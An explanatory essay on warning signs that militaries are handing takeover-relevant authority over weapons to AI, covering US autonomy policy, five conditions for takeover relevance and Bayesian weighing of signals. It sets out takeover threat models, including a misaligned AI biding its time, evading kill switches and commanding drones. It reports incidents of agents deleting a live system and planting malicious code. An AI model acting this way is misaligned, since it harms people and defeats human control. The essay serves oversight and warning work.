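# Warning signs that military delegation to AI has become relevant to an AI takeover

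## How a military gives software authority to use force

Military delegation to AI means giving an AI system authority to make a decision that a soldier or commander would otherwise make. The decision may be as minor as which of several hundred drone images an analyst should look at next, or it may be whether to fire. Armed forces have handed some of these decisions to machines for decades. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could detect and destroy enemy radars without an operator picking out each one. Militaries are under pressure to delegate more, largely because drones are numerous and people to operate them are scarce. Drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.

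Delegation of this kind also appears in some accounts of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power from people and hold it. In these accounts, the AI systems use weapons that a military has placed under their control. Judging whether a military is doing this requires knowing the steps of an attack and who may approve each one. The United States is the easiest country to examine because it publishes its policy on autonomy in weapons.

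### The steps of an attack

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from first detecting a target to checking the damage after a strike. US forces usually teach the steps as find, fix (identify), track, target (decide), engage (strike) and assess. At any step, software can advise, so that nothing happens until a person acts on its output; act under supervision, while a person watches and can stop it; or act alone. For example, a brigade might want to destroy a rocket launcher hidden near a village.

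Finding the launcher requires searching through sensor data. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, takes in feeds from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic detectors and electronic-warfare receivers, along with reports that civilians send through chatbots. Software in an advisory role marks a suspicious shape on a screen. Software with more authority sends a drone for a closer look while an operator watches, or runs the whole search by itself. Intelligence staff are responsible for this step, under a commander who decides where the sensors go.

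Someone then has to establish that the shape is a launcher and not a farm lorry, and that it belongs to the enemy. CSIS notes that automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine. An analyst can still check the label before anyone relies on it, but if nobody does, a mistake carries into every later step. Tracking, or keeping a sensor on the launcher as it moves, is less contentious because a sensor operator oversees it and following a vehicle does not in itself harm anyone.

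A commander with authority over the type of strike decides whether to attack, weighing whether the target is lawful, whether current orders allow the attack, and who else might be hurt. Software can advise the commander by ranking targets or matching each to a weapon. It can also act under supervision, selecting the launcher and proceeding unless an operator objects. If it acts alone, it selects targets and attacks them on authority that a person gave earlier. Most drones now used in Ukraine are far from acting alone. On either side, hitting a target with one small drone typically takes three to six people: a pilot, an operator who watches sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

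Even where a commander still has to approve targets, speed can make that approval a weak check. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 raised this concern (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer with a few seconds to approve a target can refuse it, but has little chance of finding a reason to.

Weapons often carry out the strike itself with a good deal of autonomy, but nobody regards this as giving them the decision to attack. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, operators chose the final targets on their screens. The drones could then correct their flight paths after losing radio contact and detonate on impact. The crew or operator who launches a weapon is responsible for this step, within the limits of the commander's order.

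The last step is assessment, in which analysts compare images from before and after the attack and the commander decides whether to strike again. Software can do the comparison. If it can also order a second attack based on its own assessment, the whole sequence can repeat without anyone approving it.

### Doctrine, rules of engagement and weapons policy

Three bodies of rules govern these steps. Doctrine sets out how a force should plan and fight at every step. Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where and against whom a force may use weapons, so they apply mainly to the decision and the strike. Weapons policy determines which weapons a military may develop, test and field, and in which modes its forces may use them.

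In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised joint targeting doctrine but did not publish it, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg story. Existing procedures assumed that a human operator starts each action, but the revised text envisages systems in which AI could start some steps while a responsible person supervises. The change leaves open who approves the attack.

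A weapon's technical ability doesn't show how much authority it has been given to use force. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article on the law and policy site Just Security, gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US defence company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator who supervises and can intervene. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each target. A change in settings and orders could switch the same drone between these two arrangements without any physical change that an outsider could see.

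Per-engagement approval requires a person to authorise each attack before it happens, while standing authority is a permission that holds until someone withdraws it. Under per-engagement approval, an officer looks at a particular rocket launcher near a particular village and approves the attack. Under standing authority, the officer might permit attacks on any rocket launcher inside a marked area until nightfall, and the weapon would then select launchers that the officer has never seen. The officer still makes a decision, but makes it earlier and with less information about each target.

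Standing authority can be narrow, such as permission to attack radars for two hours over an empty stretch of sea, or broad, such as open-ended permission to attack armed vehicles across a province. Under US policy, a weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must stop or obtain further input from the operator.

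### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

That requirement comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive by September 3, 2026, so a newer text may have replaced the 2023 wording.

The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role, not by how advanced the technology is. Much public debate instead describes humans as in, on or out of "the loop". The *Defense Primer* (March 2026), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, matches these terms to the directive's categories.

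| Category in the directive | What happens after activation | Common name | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous | The weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected | Human in the loop | Fire-and-forget missiles; the Altius, as operators reportedly use it |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon selects and engages targets, and an operator can step in and stop it | Human on the loop | The Altius, as Anduril has marketed it |
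| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon selects and engages targets with no further operator intervention | Human out of the loop | The Harpy; reportedly Russia's V2U drone |

The Department of Defense's glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further ...". This category includes operator-supervised weapons, which a human "on the loop" can override. A public assurance that people "supervise" a system therefore does not show that they approve its attacks.

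The boundary of the semi-autonomous category is harder to define because an operator may select either a single target or a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a type of tank. Just Security gives the example of a swarm of drones sent against a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one at a time, and whether the commander who approved the original target would be held responsible for an unlawful strike. In such a case, a weapon could shift from semi-autonomous to autonomous use without anyone deciding that it should.

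Real weapons are also hard for outsiders to classify under the directive. Russia deployed the V2U drone in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. CSIS also calls the drone fully autonomous, but says that no country has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a single platform and that Russia has come closest. Both descriptions are based on what the drone can do, while the directive's categories also depend on what the operators intend and permit, which is much harder to learn from a captured drone.

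All these weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this phrase requires broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, including a judgment that the use will comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. It does not require manual control of the weapon, or a person's approval of every attack, as many readers assume. A commander who studies an area, concludes that an autonomous weapon is suitable there and launches it has exercised human judgment in this sense, even if the weapon then selects every target. Contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit such weapons.

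The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, according to a 2018 US government white paper, which rejected any single level of judgment for every context. The right level can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare, and even between functions of one weapon. There is a reasonable case for this flexibility, since a ship under missile attack has seconds to respond, while a planned strike on a building may allow days. But it leaves outsiders without a fixed standard for measuring change.

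*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill from June 2026 in which the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed that systems must allow human supervision, include a means of stopping them, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It was uncertain whether the draft would become law. Its requirements would keep a human "on the loop", able to supervise a system and stop it, but would not require a human to approve each use of force.

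The directive also covers only weapon systems, which leaves out unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and any other autonomous system that is not a weapon. It does not clearly cover software that picks targets for a hundred drones but carries no explosive itself. CSIS argues that such software can select and engage targets in the sense the directive's definition describes, and that the Pentagon should treat it as a weapon system in its own right.

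### The takeover concern and the public baseline

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers and users intended. To take power by force, such a system would ordinarily first have to acquire the means, by building weapons, breaking into the networks that control them, or persuading people to fight for it. Each route is difficult and gives people a chance to notice. An AI that already commands weapons does not need to take any of these routes, because its orders go through the proper channels and the soldiers around it expect them. The risk depends on the AI being able to plan well beyond a single strike, so even a highly autonomous homing missile is of little concern. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, are more plausible candidates. Only some delegations would be takeover-relevant, meaning they would materially help such an AI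 seize or hold power by force.

The Department of Defense "is not publicly known to be using" Anthropic's model Claude or any other frontier model within autonomous weapon systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), which was updated on April 21 during a dispute over the terms on which the military could use Claude. The military was already using frontier models for other work, and Anthropic listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses of Claude. In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

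Later reports are consistent with the April statement but do not confirm that it still holds in December 2026. According to Amoussou, a defence official told Bloomberg in June that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own. In July, Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but this narrower point does not cover the models inside the weapons. The Pentagon is also building an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together, with a first operating capability due by October 1, 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a planning memo of November 30 that Vincent obtained. The memo deals with appointments, legal authorities and deadlines, and the article does not mention frontier models.

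A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) declined to discuss how Directive 3000.09's review process applied to any particular weapon. Officials would respond in much the same way whether or not a frontier model had entered review, so the lack of a publicly known case doesn't show that there hasn't been one.

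Four changes would suggest that AI is moving from support work towards command of force. Rules of engagement could stop requiring a person to approve each attack and rely on a standing permission instead. Software agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps, could start assigning tasks to many platforms at once. AI systems could gain access to command networks, which a force uses to share its picture of the battle and send orders, and especially write access, which would let them change the data or send orders themselves. Officials could grant waivers that let autonomous weapons skip the senior review that Directive 3000.09 would otherwise require.

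## What the indicators are meant to detect and how much one can prove

Five conditions identify the delegations that would be relevant to a takeover, and someone with access to the right documents and staff could check each of them. The conditions cover only what a misaligned system could do from the position a military had given it, because whether an AI is actually misaligned is very hard to observe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), for example, describes a hypothetical nuclear command system that presents flawless logs of authentications and confirmations while its internal processes tend towards a launch.

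### Five conditions for takeover relevance

The system must be general enough to plan a seizure of power, which means working out which sites to hold and which units might interfere, then revising the plan when something goes wrong. One test is to give the system an unfamiliar goal that needs several units and see whether it recovers when a step fails. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes how general-purpose AI went in about five years from generating text to completing tasks that would take people hours, days or even weeks. Frontier models already largely meet this condition, so the other four conditions are more useful for telling systems apart.

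The AI system must have standing authority, which can be checked by asking whether an attack would go ahead if everyone in the chain of command did nothing. If it would lapse, a person still holds the decision. A civilian case shows how much a broad permission can cover. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix and chose to delete and rebuild the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Nobody had asked for that, but the agent evidently had the permissions to do it.

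The authority must also cover many platforms, though there is no fixed threshold. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to take over a state, notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. A thousand armed drones around a capital might therefore matter more than ten thousand spread along a distant front. An assessor would need to know how many platforms there are, where they are, and what could stop them.

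For military delegation to become relevant to a takeover, copies of one model must be used in many units. If thirty brigades use thirty unrelated systems, a misaligned system gains only one brigade, and the other twenty-nine can oppose it. But if all thirty run the same model, they share its flaws and could act alike without communicating. Forethought recommends buying military AI from several independent providers for a related reason. The Pentagon's agreements with eight AI companies in May 2026 are a step in that direction, although it could still use one model for most of the work. Using different models gives only partial protection. In AI 2027, a detailed fictional scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, the leading American and Chinese systems are both misaligned, with somewhat different goals, and they make a deal at humanity's expense.

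The final condition is that people cannot withdraw the authority quickly. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" from those where it is impossible, and quite ordinary software could put a military in the first situation. A brigade that has reassigned its human drone coordinators can still switch off the agent that replaced them, but doing so mid-battle means losing its drones too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) raises the more speculative possibility that a sufficiently advanced system would recognise a kill switch as an obstacle and get around it. The practical checks are whether a stop order travels over a channel the system does not control, how many minutes it takes, and whether the unit has rehearsed working without the system.

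Three cases show how the conditions apply.

| Condition | A ship's automatic gun | A chatbot that drafts supply orders | One agent that directs a thousand drones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General enough to plan | No | Yes | Yes, if it runs on a frontier model |
| Standing authority | Yes, while the crew leaves it in automatic mode | No, an officer sends each order | Depends on the rules of engagement |
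| Many platforms | No | None directly | Yes |
| Copies in many units | Yes, across a fleet | Probably | Depends on what other units use |
| Hard to withdraw quickly | No | No | Depends on remaining staff and the stop channel |

Counting autonomous weapons is a poor way to measure the takeover risk from military delegation to AI. The most autonomous weapon most navies own is a gun that can fire on an incoming missile without anyone approving the shot. It is not relevant to a takeover, because it can only calculate where a missile will be in the next few seconds. A software fault might cause it to shoot down a friendly aircraft, which would be a terrible accident but would not contribute to a takeover.

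The chatbot may be far more capable than the gun, but it commands nothing. It could become relevant to a takeover without any new order if officers stopped reading its drafts before sending them, since it would then in effect decide which units receive fuel and ammunition. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in AI, security and open-source investigation and found that this kind of unintended delegation was a recurring concern. As an agent proves useful, its operators review its work less critically, lose track of what it has done and hand over authority they never meant to give.

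The drone agent is the hard case because its description doesn't settle whether it meets most of the conditions. If an officer approves each strike and neighbouring units use other software, the agent is a powerful tool under human control. If the same model directs drones for thirty brigades under standing permission, and the people who used to coordinate those drones have gone, it meets all five conditions. Strength on one condition can also partly make up for weakness on another. For example, an agent with enough drones in a decisive place might not need copies of itself anywhere else.

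### The argument from delegation to takeover

The case for worrying about such delegations rests on four premises:

1. Militaries under competitive pressure will give AI systems authority that meets the conditions.
2. At least one of those systems will be misaligned, and the people who deployed it will not know.
3. That system will use its authority to take power once it can expect to succeed.
4. The people and forces outside its control will be unable to stop it.

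If all four hold, delegation leads to takeover. If each is merely possible, delegation raises the chance of one.

The claim about competitive pressure rests more on scenarios than on data. Forethought expects militaries to be cautious about automation, but thinks that rapid advances by rivals would push them to move faster and that a government facing war might see deploying a poorly vetted system as the lesser evil. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a more gradual scenario, in which human operators at first command drone fleets remotely, then hand almost all control to AI because only software can coordinate tens of millions of drones. In AI 2027, an AI called Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, and they set aside their discomfort about taking people out of the loop.

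Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that a government worn down by a long war may use AI for intelligence, coordination and decision-making in place of people it no longer has. This, they argue, would give a misaligned system more information, power and autonomy. They call this the most speculative part of their work and decline to quantify it. They add that the effect could reverse if AI supported human decisions and left effective oversight in place.

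There is better evidence for hidden misalignment. In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues listed seven warning behaviours, including deception, resistance to shutdown and the covert pursuit of other goals, and reported that each had appeared in experiments, academic research or deployed products. They also wrote that hard evidence of AI's potential to escape control did not yet exist. An August column, Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), describes several weeks in which some of the most advanced systems acted against their makers' intentions. One was an Anthropic agent that tried to plant malicious code in open-source software. Such incidents show that developers do not fully control what their systems do, but they are far from proof that any system has a long-term plan to take power.

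A military's own tests might also come too late. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) says there is a significant chance that AI companies will hand parts of their research to a misaligned agent with an employee's permissions, and that this agent could then shape its successors. A military that later bought one of those successors would be testing a system produced by compromised research, and its test methods may have come partly from the same research.

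The hardest premise for observers to test is that a misaligned system would wait before acting. In AI 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup at the end of 2027, but it holds back because people could probably still shut it down. It spreads through the government and the armed forces, and its successor doesn't attack until mid-2030. If a real system behaved this way, it would obey for years whether it was loyal or waiting for a better chance, so a good record would be weak evidence of safety.

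The final premise concerns soldiers, whose cooperation a coup today needs. Forethought attributes the rarity of coups in mature democracies to soldiers who stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. A force that runs without soldiers lacks that check, though any other units that still have people in them may keep it.

The premises form a chain, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gave each premise a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance that all of them hold at about 6 percent. Changes in orders, software, access and review are evidence mainly about the first premise. They also bear somewhat on the last, since they may show how easily people could take the authority back, but a rule of engagement is not evidence about a model's goals.

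### Objections and replies

An AI takeover may not need weapons. In AI 2027, the AI systems gain most of their power through good advice, ordinary lobbying and control of industry. They kill most people with engineered diseases and use drones only to hunt down the survivors. Armed force still matters in the scenario because, well before the attack, everyone knows that people would lose a fight against the machines, so anyone who grows suspicious can do little about it. Even so, the absence of the indicators would be weak evidence against a takeover by persuasion or disease.

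An AI might also gain access that nobody granted. Forethought describes how a group with far better hacking tools than anyone else could seize many military systems at once, especially if those systems shared software and therefore had the same weaknesses. A misaligned AI could in principle do the same. But a hacker gains only what the hacked system controls, and in April 2025 Forethought judged military systems neither autonomous nor widespread enough for this to produce a coup. Each new delegation gives a hacker more to gain, so signs of delegation are useful here too. Forethought also describes a route in which someone uses advanced AI and automated factories to build a private drone army in secret. That route needs no military delegation, so it would produce none of the four signals.

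People could misuse the same authority, which is Forethought's main concern. A head of state might insist that military robots obey even his illegal orders, and those robots could satisfy all five conditions while being perfectly aligned with him. The signals therefore do not show which of the two dangers is present. The dangers also overlap somewhat. Forethought notes that a coup carried out with secretly misaligned AI might succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself. A LessWrong comment on *AI-enabled coups* suggests this could happen because the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it at the same time.

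The difference matters more for remedies. Restoring one commander's right to approve every attack helps if the AI disobeys orders, but not if the commander is disloyal. Forethought proposes that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that orders should pass through several officials. This would help in both cases, provided the AI respected the arrangement.

The last objection is that militaries may never give up enough authority for any of this to matter, and at present the evidence mostly favours it. Small drones in Ukraine still typically need several people each, and the Pentagon has not publicly put a frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. Kempkey and colleagues point out that armed forces also want reliable and predictable systems, which may outweigh gains in speed. Defenders of the argument answer that a few battalions can be enough, that war changes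 what commanders will accept, and that militaries can lose authority through inattention. These answers show only that the objection could be wrong. The indicators test this objection more directly than the others. It will look much stronger if models keep improving for years and officers still approve each attack.

### What an indicator is

Intelligence agencies began compiling lists of indicators in about 1948 to detect Soviet preparations for war. The classic author on their use is Cynthia Grabo, a strategic warning analyst for the US Department of Defense for 30 years, who wrote *Warning Intelligence* (1987). Warning analysts distinguish an indicator, which is a step they expect an adversary might take, from an indication, which is information that someone is taking it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply this distinction to AI. "Rules of engagement drop approval of each attack" is an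 indicator. A leaked order that drops this approval for one command is an indication, and its value as evidence depends on whether the leak is genuine and what else the order contains.

An indicator need not cause what it indicates. Trains carrying ammunition to a border are good evidence of a coming invasion, but blocking one railway line may only send the ammunition by road. Some signs of delegation are part of the delegation itself, such as a commander signing a standing permission to attack. Others only accompany it. For example, a shortage of drone pilots might lead an army to buy coordination software and, separately, to loosen its rules on approval. Cancelling the software would remove one sign but leave the looser rules in force.

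Officials who know that outsiders are watching for a warning sign can remove it without changing how much authority the military delegates to AI. For example, if a waiver of review attracts criticism, a ministry can classify the next weapon as semi-autonomous so that it needs no waiver.

Warning also depends on measuring how much each indicator should change a person's mind, rather than counting how many have occurred. A major crisis may produce only a small fraction of the listed steps, and collectors detect even fewer. Bollinger and colleagues rate procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings as highly feasible to monitor but of only medium value for detecting that an institution is losing control of its AI. A dozen findings from such records could be weaker evidence than one well-sourced document about who approves attacks.

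### How far one signal should move an estimate

The likelihood ratio is that measure. It is the probability of seeing the signal if the feared development is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the development is not real. Bayes' rule then gives the new estimate:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst thinks there is a 5 percent chance (odds of 1 to 19) that a certain military is handing takeover-relevant authority to an AI. The chance of an actual takeover would be lower.

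A weak signal, perhaps the purchase of software that coordinates drones, has a probability of 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.4 if it is not, because militaries often buy such software as part of ordinary modernisation. A strong signal, perhaps an order that drops the requirement for attacks to be approved across a whole theatre, has a probability of 0.5 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it is not.

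In a hypothetical group of 2,000 militaries in the same position, 100 are handing over the authority and 1,900 are not. The weak signal appears in 80 of the 100 and in 760 of the 1,900, so about 9.5 percent of the 840 militaries that show it are handing over the authority. The strong signal appears in 50 of the 100 and in 95 of the 1,900, so the share is about 34 percent of the 145 that show it.

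| What the analyst sees | Probability if real | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate, from 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak signal | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 9.5% |
| No weak signal | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 1.7% |
| Strong signal | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 34% |
| No strong signal | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 2.7% |
| Two independent weak signals | 0.64 | 0.16 | 4 | 17% |
| Two weak signals from one budget decision | 0.76 | 0.368 | 2.07 | 9.8% |

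If the danger is real, the weak signal is more likely to appear than the strong one, but it raises the estimated probability of danger much less because harmless explanations also produce it more often. Even after seeing the strong signal, the analyst would still think the danger is probably not real, because the starting estimate was so low.

Not seeing the strong signal lowers the estimate only to about 2.7 percent, because that signal fails to appear in half of the dangerous cases. Not seeing the weak signal lowers it more, to 1.7 percent, because that signal appears in four out of five dangerous cases. Both figures assume that the analyst would see the signal if it occurred. If secrecy hid four out of five strong signals, equally in dangerous and harmless cases, seeing none would lower the estimate only to about 4.6 percent.

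The method's weak point is the source of its probabilities. Nobody has a record of past AI takeovers that would show how often a signal came first, and Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that they could not validate their framework because no real loss-of-control incident has been confirmed. Analysts have to estimate the probabilities from how militaries have adopted earlier weapons, from exercises and from expert judgement. Small errors in these estimates can change the result considerably, so analysts should report a range. If harmless modernisation produced the strong signal 15 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, the ratio would fall from 10 to 3.3 and the new estimate from 34 percent to about 15 percent.

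### Combining several signals

If two signals are independent, an analyst can multiply their likelihood ratios. Two weak signals with a ratio of 2 each give a combined ratio of 4, which raises the estimate from 5 percent to about 17 percent. Signals are independent in this sense if learning of one does not change the probability of the other, whether the analyst assumes that the danger is real or that it is not.

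Signals about a single military will often fail this test. Suppose one budget decision pays for both a drone-coordination programme and the network link it needs. A reporter who finds the software contract will very probably find the link contract too, whatever the military's intentions. In the table, the second signal follows the first 95 percent of the time if the danger is real and 92 percent of the time if it is not, so it multiplies the odds by only about 1.03. This raises the estimate from 9.5 percent to 9.8 percent. An analyst who treated the two signals as independent would wrongly report 17 percent.

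Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that they could count the spread of AI capabilities more than once, because it drives several of their paths from small wars to catastrophe. Warning signs can be double-counted in a similar way. Analysts can guard against this by checking whether a single memo, contract or budget line explains two observations and, if so, counting them as one. Likewise, five news articles based on the same leak count as one signal.

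Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and fail to connect related signals. In 1962, one group of American analysts followed Soviet behaviour over Berlin and another followed Latin America. The groups worked largely apart, and almost until the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba they mostly failed to see that the oddities each had noticed might be related. Some warning specialists concluded that agencies need staff who work only on warning. The CIA's analytic directorate has long held instead that "every analyst is a warning analyst", according to the editor's note to Davis (2003). With military AI, the evidence is spread among defence reporters, budget analysts, lawyers and AI researchers, most of whom have no reason to compare notes. An easy first step would be a shared chronology that orders events by when they happened rather than when they became known.

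### When a signal should lead to action

Whether to act on an estimate of 9.5 percent depends on how much harm a false alarm (acting when the danger is not real) would do compared with a miss (failing to act when it is). If C is the harm from a false alarm and L the harm from a miss, acting is worthwhile when the probability exceeds C ÷ (C + L). If a miss is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 10 percent. In the example, the probability stays just below that threshold after one weak signal or the pair of signals from a single budget decision. Two independent weak signals or one strong signal would raise it above the threshold.

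No choice of indicators avoids both misses and false alarms. The weak signal misses only a fifth of the dangerous cases but goes off in 40 percent of the harmless ones, while the strong signal rarely goes off without cause but misses half of the dangerous cases. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 percent chance of the worst outcome should make loss of control a national security priority. By the formula above, this means treating a miss as at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm. That seems reasonable when the response is to pay attention, but much less obviously so when it is to take a working system away from troops under fire.

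Past warnings are also hard to evaluate. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, challenges the habit of sorting them into successes and failures. Doing so would be especially misleading here, because a warning that persuades a ministry to restore human approval will look like a false alarm afterwards.

Even a good estimate achieves nothing if nobody has agreed how to respond to it. In late October 1950, American-led forces in Korea detected Chinese troops there and captured some of them. By mid-November, an intelligence committee in Washington had reached a judgement that gave substantial warning of a major Chinese intervention. Nobody ordered the forces to halt their advance towards the Chinese border or to prepare defences, and the Chinese offensive began on 26 November. The National Intelligence University (2024) therefore treats warning and response as one process, in which warnings are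 meant to prompt a decision.

AI 2027 describes a fictional failure of the same kind. Researchers find several signs that an AI is working against its makers, and someone leaks their memo to the press. But no one has decided beforehand how much evidence should stop the project, and a rival is two months behind. A committee votes six to four to continue, with quick fixes that make the warning signs go away.

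Work on AI has paid little attention to this part of the problem. Gruetzemacher finds that writing on loss of control deals almost exclusively with alignment and prevention and neglects how to respond once control is lost. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define warning levels from 0 to 5, partly so that officials and engineers can agree on responses before a threshold is crossed. But these levels track how AI systems behave, so a military could hand a great deal of authority to AI and stay at level 0 while its systems behaved well.

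For military delegation, an agreement would need to name who must act on each signal, what they must do and by when. A higher estimate can justify a stronger response. Asking a question at a legislative hearing takes so little effort that a 9.5 percent estimate easily justifies it, while demanding to see the orders themselves might require a second, independent signal. Suspending an AI agent's authority in wartime would require far stronger evidence, and the unit would need to have already practised fighting without the agent.

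## Rules of engagement that no longer require approval of each attack

This warning sign is an order, already in effect, that lets AI-directed weapons attack targets no person has individually approved, in a type of operation where the same military used to require approval of each one. A drone that could attack on its own doesn't count if its operators' orders forbid it to, and neither does a planning paper about a future war. The order counts even if a supervisor watches the weapons and can call them off, because the attacks would go ahead if the supervisor did nothing.

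### From approving each shot to standing permission

Under the strictest rules, a person authorises every shot. An officer who wants to hit a rocket launcher near a village with three missiles gives three orders, and can stop after the first if a bus drives up. Under slightly looser rules, the officer approves the launcher as a target and the crew fire as often as they need to. Still looser rules permit attacks on a class of targets, such as any rocket launcher inside a marked area until nightfall. Under the loosest rules, the permission lasts until someone withdraws it.

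Approvals per engagement, the number of approvals divided by the number of separate targets attacked, is a simple measure of movement along this scale. If one approval releases 200 drones and each finds and attacks its own target, the ratio is 1 ÷ 200, or 0.005. The figures below are invented.

| What a person approves | What the software decides | Example | Approvals per engagement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
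| Each shot | How to reach the aim point | Three missiles at one launcher, with an order for each | 3 |
| Each target | At most, the number and timing of shots | One order to destroy one launcher | 1 |
| A class of targets, in one area, for a set period | Which launchers to attack, and when | One order, 40 launchers attacked by nightfall | 0.025 |
| A class of targets, until further notice | Which targets to attack, for as long as the order stands | One order, 5,000 attacks in six months | 0.0002 |

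Officers no longer approve each attack once they approve classes of targets instead of individual ones. For takeover risk, when the permission expires matters at least as much. If a system has permission only until nightfall, someone must renew it every day, so people who grow suspicious can let it lapse. If the permission is open-ended, they have to notice a problem, agree on it and get an order through to revoke it.

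The measure needs two counting rules. If a commander studies 200 targets and signs a single sheet approving them all, that counts as 200 approvals, because a person considered each target. If 200 drones attack the same bridge, that counts as one engagement. Without these rules, a large planned air raid would look like a sharp loss of human control.

Even with them, a figure of 1 is not much reassurance. An army could have an officer approve each launch of a hunting drone without any officer knowing what the drone would hit. Officers could also approve every target without looking at it. A low figure is therefore better evidence of delegation than a high one is of control. Comparing one force's figures over time is most useful, since a fall from 1 to 0.005 means that someone has changed who decides, whatever the official language.

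### Practices that resemble the signal

Automatic defences on ships and at bases have very few approvals per engagement, because once a crew switches the system on, it may fire at a dozen missiles without further approval. Sari (2026) notes that militaries have so far used such systems mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places where civilians are mostly absent. These defences also protect a single ship or base and cannot move on their own, so they would be little use for seizing a capital. Sari expects advances in AI to spread autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and places, which would be worth watching. For example, a base defence that ordinarily just shoots down incoming rockets might also be permitted to send drones to hunt the launch crews 20 kilometres away.

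In a pre-planned strike, a general or the general's staff has examined the specific target, even if the general signed the order a week before launch. Such strikes can look like delegation because nobody approves anything on the day. The target may change after approval, for instance if a headquarters moves out of a building and a family moves in. That can cause a terrible mistake, but it doesn't give any software more authority.

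Most forces also let soldiers fire in self-defence without asking anyone. This full standing authority would become relevant if a military extended it to software, so that a program judged whether an approaching truck showed hostile intent. Drones could then attack almost anywhere in the name of self-defence if they were sent forward until somebody shot at them.

Weapons that home in on a target after launch are the easiest to mistake for this warning sign, especially in news reports about "AI drones". CNAS (2021), a Washington research institute, describes how the US military gradually automated the finding, tracking and ranking of targets, the timing of shots and the final approach. A missile that follows the tank its operator chose is only steering itself. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between drone and pilot, and a drone that carries on towards the truck its pilot chose is doing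 much the same. If the drone loses that truck and attacks another, nobody has approved the new target, although the attack looks identical from the ground to one that was approved.

Modern militaries do all four of these things whether or not they are moving towards giving an AI broad control of force, so these practices are very weak evidence that they are.

### Lavender and approval that exists only on paper

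Even when rules require a person to approve each target, the approval can become a formality. The best-known allegation of this concerns Lavender, a system that Israel's army used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972, reported that the army had used AI to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight.

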